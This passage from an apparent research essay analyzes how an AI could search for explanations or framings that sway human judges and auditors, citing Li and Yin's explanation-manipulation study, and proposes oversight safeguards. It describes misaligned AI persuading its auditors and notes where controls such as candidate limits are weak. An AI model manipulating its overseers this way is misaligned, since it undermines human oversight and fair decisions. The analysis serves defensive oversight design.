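The formulas don't depend on the searcher's motives. Suppose an honest AI looks for the explanation that will help the most people understand a medical treatment. It will also tend to overrate its highest-scoring explanation, and that explanation's real gain is again ρ·σ_T·κ_N, now measured in correct answers.

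In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin trained models to predict people's decisions and used the same models for harmful and helpful purposes. Participants judged people's incomes, defendants' risk of reoffending, or whether a text was biased or toxic. They saw an AI's recommendation and an explanation with numbers showing how much each feature of the case contributed to it. The models predicted participants' decisions with 65% to 79% accuracy, depending on the task, and Li and Yin used them to change the numbers in ways that would steer people toward chosen answers.

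When explanations were altered to steer people toward biased answers, such as high incomes for men and low incomes for women, people's decisions became less fair, although the evidence was weaker in the toxicity task. When explanations were altered to steer people toward correct answers, people became more accurate in every task except toxicity, where they were already right more than 80% of the time; there were four tasks in total. Participants did not rate the altered explanations as less transparent or useful in either case.

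An AI that tries to steer people toward correct answers has a further source of error, because it can misidentify the correct answer. A manipulative AI doesn't have this problem, because its target answer need not be correct. Suppose the first AI can raise the share of verdicts for whichever answer it favors by 2.5 percentage points, and it favors the correct one 80% of the time. The share of correct verdicts then rises by only 0.8 × 2.5 − 0.2 × 2.5 = 1.5 points.

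It is also questionable whether steering is honest. Even Li and Yin's helpful explanations did not describe how the AI had reached its recommendation, because the researchers had chosen the numbers for their effect on people. An honest AI could avoid this by searching only among accurate explanations and testing them on past cases with known answers. It could also tell judges about the search, ask them what was unclear and show them several versions, which would expose a manipulative AI if it did the same.

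Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an AI for a cooperative goal, which was to equalize its earnings with a human player's in a ten-round investment game. It left a smaller earnings gap than an AI trained to maximize its own earnings. Making people harder to predict would make both AIs less effective.

### What those who rely on verdicts can change

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues warn that misaligned AI systems could try to persuade the people who audit them. An organization that depends on auditors' verdicts can limit what is available to an AI searching for a persuasive framing. The table starts with the middle case, an accuracy of 0.4 and a spread of 1 point, and uses the same 1,000 proposals, with starting support from 30% to 70%. Approvals are rounded to the nearest 5.

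| What the searcher has | Real gain | Extra approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 candidates and a test of 20 finalists on people | 2.1 | 50 |
| 10,000 candidates, no test | 1.5 | 40 |
| 100 candidates, no test | 1.0 | 25 |
| 10,000 candidates, no test, accuracy halved to 0.2 | 0.8 | 20 |

Limiting an AI to 100 candidate versions instead of 10,000 still leaves it about two-thirds of its gain from searching. Such a limit is also hard to enforce, because an AI may compare possible wordings without writing them all out.

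Restricting access to records of how people respond could matter more, if it really halves accuracy. But a useful predictor may not need many records. Li and Yin collected 15 decisions from each of only 42 to 80 people per task. They urge developers to secure data on how people interact with AI, but an AI that works with the same manager every day collects such data as part of its job.

An AI can also test framings live by showing different versions of a request to different people and recording which version they approve. These tests give it new evidence that doesn't share the predictor's errors, so a company could require the AI to get permission before running them.

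Judges also partly control the margin. A panel could treat any result within 2 points of the threshold as undecided and vote again later on a version that someone else has written. This would have little effect on firm decisions and would direct the extra work to the votes that wording is most likely to change.

A large panel could also divide its members among several versions, as long as the presenter doesn't choose the versions. If k independent versions each reach an equal share of the panel, the standard deviation of their combined effect is σ_T/√k. The example plan, with 49% support and a spread of 2 points, passes 31% of the time with one arbitrary version, 16% with four, and about 2% with 16. Averaging would not remove an error common to every version, such as a false claim about the plan's cost, so someone would still have to check the facts.
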